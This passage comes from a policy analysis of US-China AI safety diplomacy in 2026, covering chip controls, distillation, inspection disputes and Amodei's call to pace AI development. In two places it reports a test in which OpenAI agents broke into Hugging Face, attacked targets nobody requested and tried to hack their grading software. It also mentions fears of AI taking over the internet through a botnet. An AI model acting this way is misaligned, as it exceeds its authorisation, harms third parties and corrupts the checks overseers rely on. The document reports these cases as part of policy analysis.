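The figure of 18 to 24 months is a forecast, and McGuire gives no calculation for it. If AI doubles in capability every four months, as he says, an eight-month lead makes the leader's models four times as capable and a 24-month lead makes them 64 times as capable. Capability has no natural unit, so these multiples are only illustrative, but they show why he considers the longer lead decisive.

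His best evidence is China's shortage of chips. He estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, he added that Huawei's best chip was about five times worse than Nvidia's and would be 17 times worse in two years. He thinks China might not have enough chips by 2027 or 2028 to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

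Chinese companies are only months behind despite this shortage and more than three years of export controls. In the podcast, both men attributed this partly to smuggled chips, rented American computers and distillation. McGuire wants to close the loopholes, and expects the controls to hurt China more as frontier models need more chips. Mallaby counted weak enforcement among the objections to the controls. He also thinks a gap of three to six months matters little compared with the time businesses and armies take to put a model to use. The lead could widen a great deal if Washington can close the loopholes, but if it cannot, tighter controls would annoy Beijing and achieve little.

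### Other sceptics

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, supports talks but opposes signing any agreement. It fears that talks will drift toward a binding agreement on bad terms, whereas McGuire would eventually accept one if the terms were good. R Street would settle for crisis channels, voluntary norms and a regular exchange of concerns. It also objected to Bessent leading the American side, arguing that the Treasury "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety". Finance officials are used to negotiating commitments and measurable targets, which R Street wants to avoid. Like R Street, many supporters of the talks want more engineers to take part.

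Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, told the Los Angeles Times that Washington needed "clear-eyed expectations anchored to our own national interests". The newspaper describes a pattern that worries people like him, in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind. It cites China's entry into the WTO and the cyber negotiations with Obama as deals that Washington came to regret.

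But Remler also thinks that China really is behind. He notes that some leaders of Chinese laboratories have said they may never catch their American competitors, and that Mythos impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". If he is right, a Chinese negotiator who asks for allowances because his country is behind is telling the truth, though Washington need not grant them. Remler's evidence also seems to conflict with McGuire's premise that China expects to catch up. Both could be right if officials are more hopeful than engineers, as they often are, but then it is the officials' opinion that matters for the talks, and that is harder to observe.

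A third group opposes formal talks because it thinks the first country to build AI that can improve itself will pull permanently ahead of everyone else. In May, Aalok Mehta described this as the prevailing logic among American policymakers. Anyone who accepts it should refuse even a short pause, because only preventing a catastrophe could make up for permanently losing the race. They should also expect China to cheat, since winning would be worth any penalty.

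The theory was also popular in the laboratories. Mallaby recalls the head of one telling him two or three years earlier that it did not matter if the chip controls leaked, because America only had to slow China down for three or four years and "we're done". AI now writes much of the code for new AI, as that executive expected, but Chinese models are still only months behind. Distillation is one reason, because a better American model also gives its imitators better training data. Mallaby adds that a law firm or a factory takes a long time to adopt even a brilliant model. McGuire partly agrees, and says the Biden administration wanted as large a lead as possible and never based its policy on a single moment of victory.

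Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese see "multiple races", in manufacturing, robotics and other uses of AI. Sheehan describes people in Washington who wonder whether this talk of applications is a "fake out" for a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere". No Chinese statement could settle that doubt, because China would say the same things whether or not it had such a programme. The funding available to developers is better evidence. Sheehan points out that investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and leading listed Chinese developers at about $20 billion each, which makes an all-out Chinese race to the frontier harder to finance, at least through the market.

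### Distillation and smuggled chips as evidence of bad faith

American sceptics often argue that a country that steals AI technology would not keep an agreement about it. In February 2026 OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs. According to Just Security, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Kratsios issued the White House memo on distillation on 23 April, three weeks before the summit.

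The memo objected to the scale of the copying and said that the copying deliberately stripped out security protections, the Los Angeles Times reported. If that is right, distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a copy without safeguards will help a criminal whom the original would refuse. The memo did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing any of this, but McGuire writes that Beijing itself is engaged in "an aggressive campaign to steal U.S. AI technology", and lists distillation and chip smuggling as parts of it.

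Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on the day the presidents met, collects the evidence on chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. According to American officials and press reports, DeepSeek trained its latest model on chips that the United States bans from sale to China. The paper also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia.

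These cases differ as evidence about good faith. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors had alleged a crime but still had to prove it. The data centres in Southeast Asia are legal, because American controls cover selling chips but not renting them. McGuire told Mallaby in the spring that DeepSeek could train its next model entirely on Microsoft's or Amazon's computers without breaking the law. A company that uses such a gap shows that the controls are incomplete, but it hasn't broken a promise.

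Distillation through false accounts is dishonest toward the American companies, but it is weaker evidence of how Beijing would treat an agreement it had signed, because the Chinese government never promised to respect OpenAI's terms of service. Still, an American may fairly ask why a state that supervises chatbots' political answers so closely did not stop the companies that make them from opening thousands of false accounts abroad. Officials may not have known, or they may not have minded. Either would be a problem for a safety agreement, which would depend on Beijing to police the same companies.

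OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in the accusations because they compete with the companies they accuse. Mallaby, who calls China a competitor "bordering on the enemy", told The Wire China that he was not sure distillation counted as stealing. A research institute at Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign as a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation".

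### What the replies propose

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings in July, reply that McGuire has the wrong kind of talks in mind, a negotiation in which each side accepts limits because the other does. They want specialists from both governments to exchange methods for testing models and reducing a short list of risks, such as cyber attacks, weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. Neither side would give anything up in return for what it heard, so neither could get the worse of a bargain. They interpret the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a similar case, in which each country wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons and the two governments negotiated only when and where to say so.

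This removes much of the reason to suspect a trap, but it would not restrain anyone unwilling to be restrained. A laboratory that found its model dangerous and wanted to release it anyway would receive good advice but could ignore it.

They agree with McGuire that export controls should stay out of the dialogue, and they quote his view that tightening the controls would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". But they add the condition that Washington should not use the safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do. McGuire's plan fails that condition, since he hopes the talks will eventually produce limits on China.

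Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, doubts that pressure and dialogue can be kept separate. Domino Theory quotes his reply to Anthropic's paper, in which he wrote that a strategy blaming Chinese progress on theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition "will make technical safety dialogue harder, not easier". The summit is some evidence against him, because Beijing agreed to a dialogue three weeks after the White House memo on distillation. But Triolo was warning about the technical dialogue itself, and sending engineers to speak frankly is harder than agreeing to hold talks.

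Mallaby goes furthest, telling The Wire China that loosening the chip controls in return for a safety pact "would be a trade worth considering". He had supported the controls in 2023 and changed his mind partly because of an eight-day visit to China in 2026, where people kept raising AI safety before he did. Under the pact he imagines, both governments would review models before release, much as regulators approve medicines, and neither would allow powerful open models. Other countries would have to follow, since none has an AI industry independent of both.

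Mallaby acknowledges the weaknesses of this chips-for-safety bargain. He had about 30 conversations, mostly with academics and company people. His Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but accelerating. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, told him that a forbidden use of AI would be hard to define in a treaty because civilian and military uses look so alike. Mallaby would not give up the controls unilaterally, and he is unsure that China would agree to a deal at all.

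Few other Americans who want talks would make that trade. Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, writes that Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety in 2026, as it did in 2024. He does not explain why, but the rest of his argument supplies a reason. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the results of Shanghai AI Lab's tests for extreme risks resembled his own company's. If China has come to see these dangers as its own problem, Washington does not need to offer it chips to discuss them. Offering chips might even do harm, by teaching Beijing that it can demand something in return for safety measures it would have taken anyway.

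Singer wants narrow talks about how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise the red teams that try to make a model misbehave before its release. He thinks neither side should explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist biology that goes into them. American developers would help decide what can be shared, although he warns that they have interests of their own.

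### Would a larger lead make China accept limits?

The case for pressure depends on the claim that China will bargain once it is far enough behind. Anthropic makes a version of this claim in a paper, arguing that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that the prospects for productive engagement on safety "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". It also argues that in the United States, a close race leads companies to rush their testing and makes governments hesitate to regulate, while a comfortable lead leaves time for both.

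Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, likens Anthropic's paper to a lobbying document. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the paper wrong, and some of its evidence comes from outside the company. CAISI found that an earlier DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreaking method was used, compared with 8% for American models. This finding supports making Chinese models safer, but it doesn't show that a larger American lead would make them safer.

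Invented numbers can illustrate the claim as a choice for Beijing. Suppose that catching up would be worth 100 to China and a mutual limit on dangerous AI would be worth 20 if Washington complied. With an eight-month gap, China gives itself a 30% chance of catching up, so racing is worth 30. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that Washington would comply, the limit is worth 16, and China refuses it. With a 24-month gap, its chance of catching up falls to 10%, so racing is worth only 10 and China accepts the limit, which is McGuire's argument. But if two years of pressure have also reduced its trust in Washington to 40%, the limit is worth only 8 and China refuses again, which is close to Triolo's fear. If fear of American models then raised the value of the limit from 20 to 40, even a distrustful China would accept, because the limit would be worth 16 and racing only 10.

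So the claim depends on whether pressure destroys China's trust faster than its hope of catching up. The historical evidence is mixed. China refused to sign the 1963 test ban, when it had no bomb, but signed the 1996 ban while still far behind, once it thought it had enough weapons to deter an attack. Its willingness to sign depended on whether it thought it had enough weapons rather than on how far behind it was. If the same is true of AI, maximum pressure would make China take longer to feel secure enough to sign.

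Mythos is a more recent test of McGuire's claim. It made the American lead look larger, some Chinese engineers despaired, and within six weeks Beijing had agreed to a dialogue. McGuire could count that as support, but Mythos also showed both governments how dangerous a model could be, and either the lead or the danger might have moved Beijing. Kimi K3 helps a little to distinguish the two explanations, because it made the gap look smaller in July and China still agreed to a standing dialogue in September. Neither decision required China to accept a limit, so the most important part of the claim remains untested.

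Building a longer lead would also take time. If tighter controls halved the speed of Chinese progress overnight, the gap would grow by half a month every month. Counting from the summit, it would take 20 months to grow from eight months to 18, which means January 2028 at the earliest, and 32 months to reach 24, which means January 2029. China would probably have a model as dangerous as Mythos well before either date. McGuire accepts that agreement would come only "down the road", but the terrorists and criminals whom Bessent wanted to stop could act before then.

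A large lead would also change American incentives. McGuire expects the United States to offer modest limits on itself when it least needs Chinese cooperation, and Beijing would have little leverage to insist on them. Anthropic replies that a comfortable leader has room to be careful. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is "not convinced" that a large American lead would necessarily produce safer outcomes. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he cites a theoretical study by Armstrong and others in which adding competitors sometimes makes a race safer. That result concerns the number of teams, not the size of the leader's advantage, so it supports him only indirectly. He also makes the practical objection that future agreements might rely on chips that can report how their owners use them, and the harder Washington works to keep American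 chips out of China, the fewer there will be in the country to do this.

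## The Chinese case for caution in 2026

Chinese writers who distrusted American motives in 2026 argued mostly about the terms of AI talks. Few said publicly that China should refuse to take part, whereas some Americans in Washington wanted no formal talks at all. But Xi had personally agreed to the dialogue in May, and scholars in China take a risk when they oppose his decisions in print, so the published Chinese debate probably leaves out some people who disliked the idea of talks.

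The cautious writers gave five main reasons. Safety offers tend to arrive at the same time as new chip controls. Joint testing could expose company secrets. A deal between two powers would weaken China's claim to speak for developing countries. Congress or a later president could cancel an American promise. And on this view, Washington starts wanting limits on a technology once it already has it.

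State media made the angriest version of this case. In June, People's Daily's *AI for good* (2026) praised the agreement to talk but accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and putting up barriers to cooperation. Government-linked institutes such as CICIR wrote more calmly. University scholars made the most detailed proposals, though they are not wholly independent. CISS, the security centre at Tsinghua, does research for the foreign, science and finance ministries, according to the Chinese edition of its *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). This work gives CISS scholars access to officials, but also a reason not to embarrass them.

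### Xi in July and Yuyuan Tantian in August

Xi (2026) opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July with a speech, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, that put China's worries about AI and its complaint about security policy in the same paragraph. He said AI must always remain under human control and called for early warning and emergency response systems. He then urged countries to oppose both "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others.

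In the Chinese text of this paragraph, Xi uses anquan both for what governments should ensure and for the excuse that some of them abuse. In a later sentence, he says that China gives equal weight to development and anquan (发展和安全并重), which the official English version translates as "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". An English reader would take that as a stronger commitment to safety than Xi made.

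Near the end of the speech, Xi called for better measures against "loss of control" (失控). According to DigiChina's *Forum*, this was his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI, although in January he had given the Politburo a similar warning about future technologies in general. The same commentary expresses doubt that the speech shows Chinese leaders worrying about misaligned models in the way foreign safety researchers do.

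The line about national security is weak evidence that Xi himself reads safety talks as a trap. PBS's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* calls it a longstanding Chinese complaint, and Xi repeated it without mentioning the United States or the coming dialogue. Thorbecke links that complaint to AI safety, arguing that officials who have watched Washington use "national security" to justify blacklists fear it will use AI safety the same way.

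On 30 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) translated parts of it and noted that the account often signals official thinking. The post described the "control" that Washington proposed as "an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies". It presented the talks as a continuation of earlier disputes, in which the United States was trying to turn its own safety boundaries into default rules for the whole world.

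The paper also set conditions for any "substantive" discussion. Washington first had to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The two countries would also have to decide together which problems were real security threats and which were only technological competition. That request is fair but would be hard to carry out, because a model that finds software flaws better than its rivals do is both a commercial success and a security threat.

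Beijing agreed to a standing dialogue in September even though its first condition had not been met. Either the post was meant to apply pressure before a negotiation, or Beijing does not yet regard the talks as substantive.

### Chips as a test of sincerity

The complaint about chips is most developed in Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at the university's centre for AI governance. The paper calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue and lists three events around the May summit. The White House issued its memo on distillation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to bring allied controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. On the day the presidents met, Anthropic published its paper urging tighter controls,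 which Science and Technology Daily called "inexplicably ill-timed".

The pattern is real and predates 2026. Washington tightened its controls a day before Xi announced his global initiative in 2023, and again two weeks after the Lima agreement in 2024. But the actions of spring 2026 came from a White House office, a congressional committee and a private company, which makes a single plan less likely. Washington was also loosening one control at the time. According to the Fudan paper, Reuters reported during the summit that the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, or roughly 750,000 in total.

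By 25 May Nvidia had delivered none of the chips. Trump said that China had chosen not to approve the purchases because it wanted to develop its own. The Fudan paper replies that he was mistaking effect for cause. American rules require the US government to receive a share of the revenue, and the chips must pass through the United States for testing, which makes Chinese buyers fear tampering or a backdoor. The paper adds that paying the share would mean accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain. These are plausible reasons to refuse, but Beijing would also have reasons to refuse the chips without these conditions, since Chinese-made processors already took more than 41% of the domestic market for AI accelerators in 2025 and the government wants that share to grow.

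Chip sales are a poor test of whether American officials are sincere about safety. Anyone can count deliveries, as the Fudan paper says, but the count measures American willingness to sell. An official who really feared what a Chinese frontier model might do would be among the least likely to approve the sale.

### Inspection and company secrets

Chinese objections to joint testing depend on how much the testers would see. In a "black-box" test, they put questions to a model and study its answers. In a "white-box" inspection, they also examine its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and perhaps its code and training data. Geopolitechs expects Beijing to treat any deep white-box inspection as a red line, because inspectors could collect secrets from companies and perhaps from the government bodies that use their models. But promises are hard to verify with black-box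 tests alone, so accepting this objection in full would produce the kind of agreement that American sceptics already reject.

The Chinese objection to inspection is weaker for published weights than for training data, unreleased models and the methods a company uses to train cheaply on scarce chips. The best-known Chinese developers publish their weights, and American and British government testers examined DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 without needing an agreement with Beijing. American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so they would give up more under mutual white-box inspection.

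The fear has some basis, because the former American officials in Chow's report recommended the talks as a way to learn about China's weaknesses. An inspector with access to a company's servers would learn far more than officials could from conversation.

Beijing does not seem to want outside monitors, Chinese or foreign, inside its AI companies. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that China has not proposed placing independent monitors in AI companies, and relies instead on duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing. A foreign inspector would therefore be asking for access that China has not proposed to give even to independent Chinese monitors.

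Some Americans in Track 2 talks accept the limits this implies and suggest cooperating on testing methods, biosecurity assessments and rules for what AI agents may do, without exchanging models. Others have proposed building a "killing switch" into frontier systems, according to Geopolitechs, but a Chinese company would want to know who else could activate it.

Not all Chinese scholars oppose sharing. In the CISS report, Qi Haotian of Peking University imagines that the two countries might one day share some results of military AI tests and information about the safety of the algorithms, to avoid dangerous misjudgements. But he warns that understanding a shared risk does not by itself stop two governments from provoking each other.

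### The objection to a two-power deal

Xi said in Shanghai that AI should be a symphony of international cooperation, not one country's solo. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) also launched at the conference. China had proposed it a year earlier, and nearly 30 countries, mostly developing ones, have supported it. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and warned against "new historical injustice" in AI. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese analysts think a quick deal with Washington would undercut this message, because a "G2" setting the rules would look like the exclusive club that China says it opposes.

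The Chinese government has held this position for years. At the Geneva talks in 2024, its delegation called for the UN to lead, which SecurityWeek's *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites 'Misuse' of AI by China* said could sideline the United States. But any worries Chinese officials have about a G2 have not kept them from bilateral talks. They made the argument for the UN in a meeting with the United States alone, and they have since agreed to the statement in Lima and to two further rounds of bilateral diplomacy.

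CICIR comes close to arguing the opposite. Its essay of 13 May, published the day Trump arrived in Beijing, said that only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead other countries toward an effective system of governance. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the essay, which cites Mythos and the International AI Safety Report and warns that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. The essay presents AI as part of the "constructive strategic stability" that CICIR wants the two powers to build. Li (2026), another CICIR scholar, was less hopeful three weeks later, fearing in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* that the concentration of AI power in a few technology companies would intensify rivalry between countries.

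Sun Chenghao of CISS tries to reconcile the two positions. He says China and the United States must go first because no global system could work without them, but denies that their cooperation is meant to create a G2.

How much a bilateral deal would hurt China's standing depends on its content. A promise to report accidents would deprive other countries of nothing, but an agreement to stop publishing powerful open models would affect countries that had no say in it. An Ethiopian delegate told the *People's Daily* that Chinese AI was especially useful because it supported Amharic, a language with more than 100 million users. If Beijing agreed with Washington to stop releasing such models openly, he could reasonably conclude that the great powers had decided his access without consulting him.

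Americans also suspect China's multilateral projects of being strategic. Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that some in Washington see WAICO as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains.

### Promises that may not last, and limits on others

Doubt about American promises is the best-supported reason for caution, since Trump revoked Biden's AI order and let the Geneva talks lapse. Some Chinese analysts fear more than cancellation. They told Geopolitechs that a future American government might use an agreement to portray China as "non-transparent" or "non-compliant", even after China had made real concessions. Trump set a precedent in 2018 when he left the nuclear deal with Iran and restored the sanctions it had lifted, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance.

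Each country has reason to doubt the other's promises. China suspended its nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, so an American could doubt a Chinese commitment to keep talking. A later withdrawal does little harm if the promise matters only while both sides keep it, such as a promise to answer the telephone. But if China gave up a line of research for five years and Washington then withdrew, China could not recover the time.

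The claim that Washington seeks limits once it holds a technology is harder to test. Bessent gave it fresh support in May when he said, as quoted in the Fudan paper, that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world". But according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest in talks to Washington's fear of losing the race. If the United States would offer talks both when it leads and when it fears falling behind, observers cannot infer an offer's purpose from its timing.

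Limits that the United States accepts for itself are better evidence, and its record on these is mixed. As Chinese critics say, the 1963 nuclear test ban came after hundreds of American tests. But Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty banning such weapons existed, and the United States committed itself to human control of nuclear weapons two years before China did. It has adopted no comparable limits on frontier AI.

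Mythos is the newest example for both sides of this argument. People familiar with Chinese officials' thinking told Bloomberg that the officials fear the United States could use such a model against them, and ask why Anthropic denies China access for normal purposes. Their complaint is partly right, because Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled firms from all its services in 2025, citing US national security. But Anthropic withheld Mythos from the general public everywhere, and the American suspension of access in June also applied to allies' citizens.

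### What the supporters of talks want

Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao and Cai Cuihong all support limited talks, but they would set different limits. Xiao, of CISS, would restrict the talks to dangers that both governments already recognise. Her September article, which first appeared in *Foreign Policy*, starts with terrorists and criminals. The two governments could agree on infrastructure that nobody should attack with AI, for example, and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber operations. Engineers from both countries would meet regularly to compare ways of testing models. She would first have the relevant agencies name emergency contacts, because neither government yet has the expertise to run anything larger.

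Xiao cites an incident in July in which OpenAI agents, during a test, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. She writes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain them, and she sees this as a reason to cooperate. An American might notice that this worked because the model was freely available, which is what worries people who want Chinese models closed.

She asks both governments to impose no new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue, and asks officials to stop describing every advance in AI as a move in a contest. The first condition was already in doubt when she wrote, since Bessent had floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after the release of Kimi K3. She also criticises Beijing, which has "yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" and so lets Americans shape the discussion. She reports that China's vulnerability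 database accused Claude of containing a backdoor and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using it, and she counts this among the reciprocal actions that could undermine the talks.

Sun wants to build on the one agreement the two countries have, the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons. He would bring in Britain, France and Russia, and later extend the statement to conventional weapons powerful enough to act as a deterrent. He would also make it more precise by dividing a possible nuclear crisis into separate decisions and assessing what AI might do wrong at each. He does not propose banning AI from nuclear command systems, because he considers a ban unrealistic and perhaps undesirable, since AI might bring some benefits there. He admits that neither country will be open about its nuclear forces soon, so his plan would make the commitment more detailed but no easier to verify.

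Cai, of Fudan University, sets the firmest conditions. She wants reciprocity, with both countries exchanging incident reports and testing methods, rather than China passively entering a review system designed by Washington alone. She would also limit the talks to serious dangers such as cyber attacks, loss of control and AI in nuclear command, so that "security" does not become an excuse to restrict open models, cloud services or scientific exchange. Her third condition is openness to developing countries. The first two would suit many Americans, including those who want narrow exchanges between specialists. The third could slow the talks if it meant waiting for dozens of governments to agree.

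Fu Ying, a former vice-minister who helps lead China's AI safety association, puts more emphasis on catastrophe. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2026, she urged countries to cooperate on catastrophic risks from AI. A year earlier, in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (2025), she had complained that some countries were trying to shut down the places where scientists work together. According to CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, she nevertheless defended the Chinese association at the Paris summit as a way to take part in international dialogue.

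Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor and one of China's best-known scholars of AI governance, sounds more worried about AI and less hopeful about Washington. In a July interview with the *People's Daily*, translated by Pekingnology (2026), he called loss of control the most concerning type of risk and said that AI must not reach the point of improving itself without human engineers. He added that more and more people in the industry were asking whether to "hit the pause button". But he saw little reason to expect more from the United States at present and put his hopes in Chinese leadership, the UN and WAICO, which he said would complement the UN rather than replace it.

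Xue's concern about self-improving AI is not typical. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese companies think self-improving AI is still far off, partly because they have too few chips to build it soon, and that policymakers seem to agree. They worry more about chatbots that mention Tiananmen Square or cause social unrest. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, told CNA that experts in the two countries largely agree on what the risks are but rank them differently.

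### Are these negotiating positions?

American sceptics can answer that all of this is positioning before a negotiation. The Yuyuan Tantian post fits that description best. It appeared while Chinese officials were still trying to learn the agenda, partly to decide whom to send. Beijing then went ahead without getting what the post demanded.

It fits the scholars less well. Zhao Hai, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for official talks to resume in January 2026, and Fu spoke in Munich in February, both before Mythos appeared and before the Treasury announced that AI would be on the summit agenda. CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue* presents an article, written after the 2023 Woodside summit, in which Tsinghua researchers already expected more from talks on crime, terrorism and social problems than from talks on military subjects,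 much as Xiao does now. This long-held preference may still be convenient, because talks on these subjects would require little of the Chinese armed forces.

Another check is to compare what people say at home with what they say abroad. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), an English essay published during the summit, makes nearly the same argument as the Chinese text in the CISS report, including the complaint that Washington treats China only as a rival. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes the broader point that many scientists give their warnings in Chinese to Chinese audiences and make no effort to publicise them abroad. This is good evidence that the warnings are more than a show for foreigners, but it doesn't reveal whether the leadership shares them.

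Even sympathetic Americans have to guess at Beijing's intentions. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* collects statements by Xi and others as evidence that Beijing wants to coordinate. MIRI is an American research institute that campaigns for an international halt to developing superhuman AI, so it has a reason to hope this is true. Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, takes a middle view in *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. She thinks Beijing takes the risks seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem.

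Published Chinese sources cannot settle the matter, because the people who make the decisions rarely explain them and editors remove what the Party does not want printed. A scholar could not easily write that Xi had been naive to agree to talks, or that China should accept American inspectors. The essays also do not show what the security services or the armed forces advise, or which ministry wins when they disagree. Beijing's choice of delegates would be somewhat more informative. Specialists who could answer questions about how Chinese laboratories test their models would give Washington real information, and a government that only wanted to complain about chips would not need to send them.

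## The dispute over slowing AI and the two summits, September to November 2026

On 12 September 2026, twelve days before Xi Jinping was due to meet Trump in Washington, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for China's cooperation in slowing AI down and for measures to hold China back. China's foreign ministry and two state newspapers attacked the essay within two days. People who suspect a trap usually have to guess the motive behind a safety proposal, but Amodei stated his. He wanted safer AI and a longer American lead, and he expected the lead to make the safety possible.

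### Two requests in one essay

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute proposed one, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He wants one now for two reasons. The first is that AI, he writes, has been improving far faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because companies use it to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The second is the July attack on Hugging Face, when a swarm of OpenAI agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded them. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

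His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same continuing access its employees have, so they could check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. Pacing, as he uses the term, would not stop companies from training models.

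The request about China's hardware adds to this plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists restrictions on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, stronger protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO's China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as 'Hostile' and 'Groundless'* (2026) quotes Amodei's prediction that these measures, if the government and companies carried them out well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

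Amodei combined the two requests because he thinks American companies can safely slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. In a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), he argues that if they slowed by more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. He says those projects could then lose control of their AI, and that even if they didn't, the Communist Party could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

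Suppose the United States leads by eight months, each country normally makes one month of progress per month, and American companies halve their speed. The halving is invented for illustration.

| Arrangement | American speed | Chinese speed | American lead after 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| American pacing alone | half | full | none |
| American pacing, while chip controls halve Chinese progress | half | half | 8 months |
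| Both countries agree to pace | half | half | 8 months |
| Chip controls halve Chinese progress, no American pacing | full | half | 16 months |

If the Americans slow down alone, China catches up after 16 months. By then American models are eight months behind where they would otherwise have been, so using up the whole lead has allowed eight months of extra safety work. Amodei thinks "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. To get that much time, he needs a longer lead, Chinese cooperation, or controls strong enough to slow China without its consent. In May, Anthropic had called for a lead of 12 to 24 months, the same length as the delay he now wants.

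The last row of the table would worry a Chinese official. China would feel tighter controls at once, whereas American pacing was voluntary and had not begun. If American companies then continued at full speed, the lead would double. Amodei's forecast of a wider lead fits that row better than the second, because a lead that companies use up by pacing does not grow. He may have meant that the lead should grow first so that companies could use it later, but Beijing would have to take that on trust. He also assured readers that a coordinated slowdown need not sacrifice "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

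The same numbers also give China a reason to sign. If the controls really halved its progress, the gap would be 16 months without an agreement and eight months with one. But this is a reason to sign only if China believes the controls work, and the state newspaper China Daily claimed in its reply to Amodei that the curbs on chips and equipment had failed to stop Chinese companies from building competitive models. Anyone who believes that will not expect the gap to grow and so has less reason to accept a limit.

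American critics also objected to the reasoning. Shultz complains that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China ignore the risk of losing control of AI, and disputes his claim that American companies are "carefully preventing" it. The attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei himself cites, supports Shultz on the second point. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what a "lead" consists of. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more of its factories, and neither advantage is enough to predict who would win a war. He also sees a contradiction between Amodei's fear that AI will escape its makers and his assumption that Chinese AI would obey the Communist Party. That criticism is less fair, because Amodei presents these as alternative outcomes, both bad.

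Bauschard's more serious worry is that a large American lead could cause the conflict it is supposed to deter. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if they thought the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. If so, a longer lead would give safety researchers more time but also give Beijing a reason to act before it was too late.

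### The replies from Beijing

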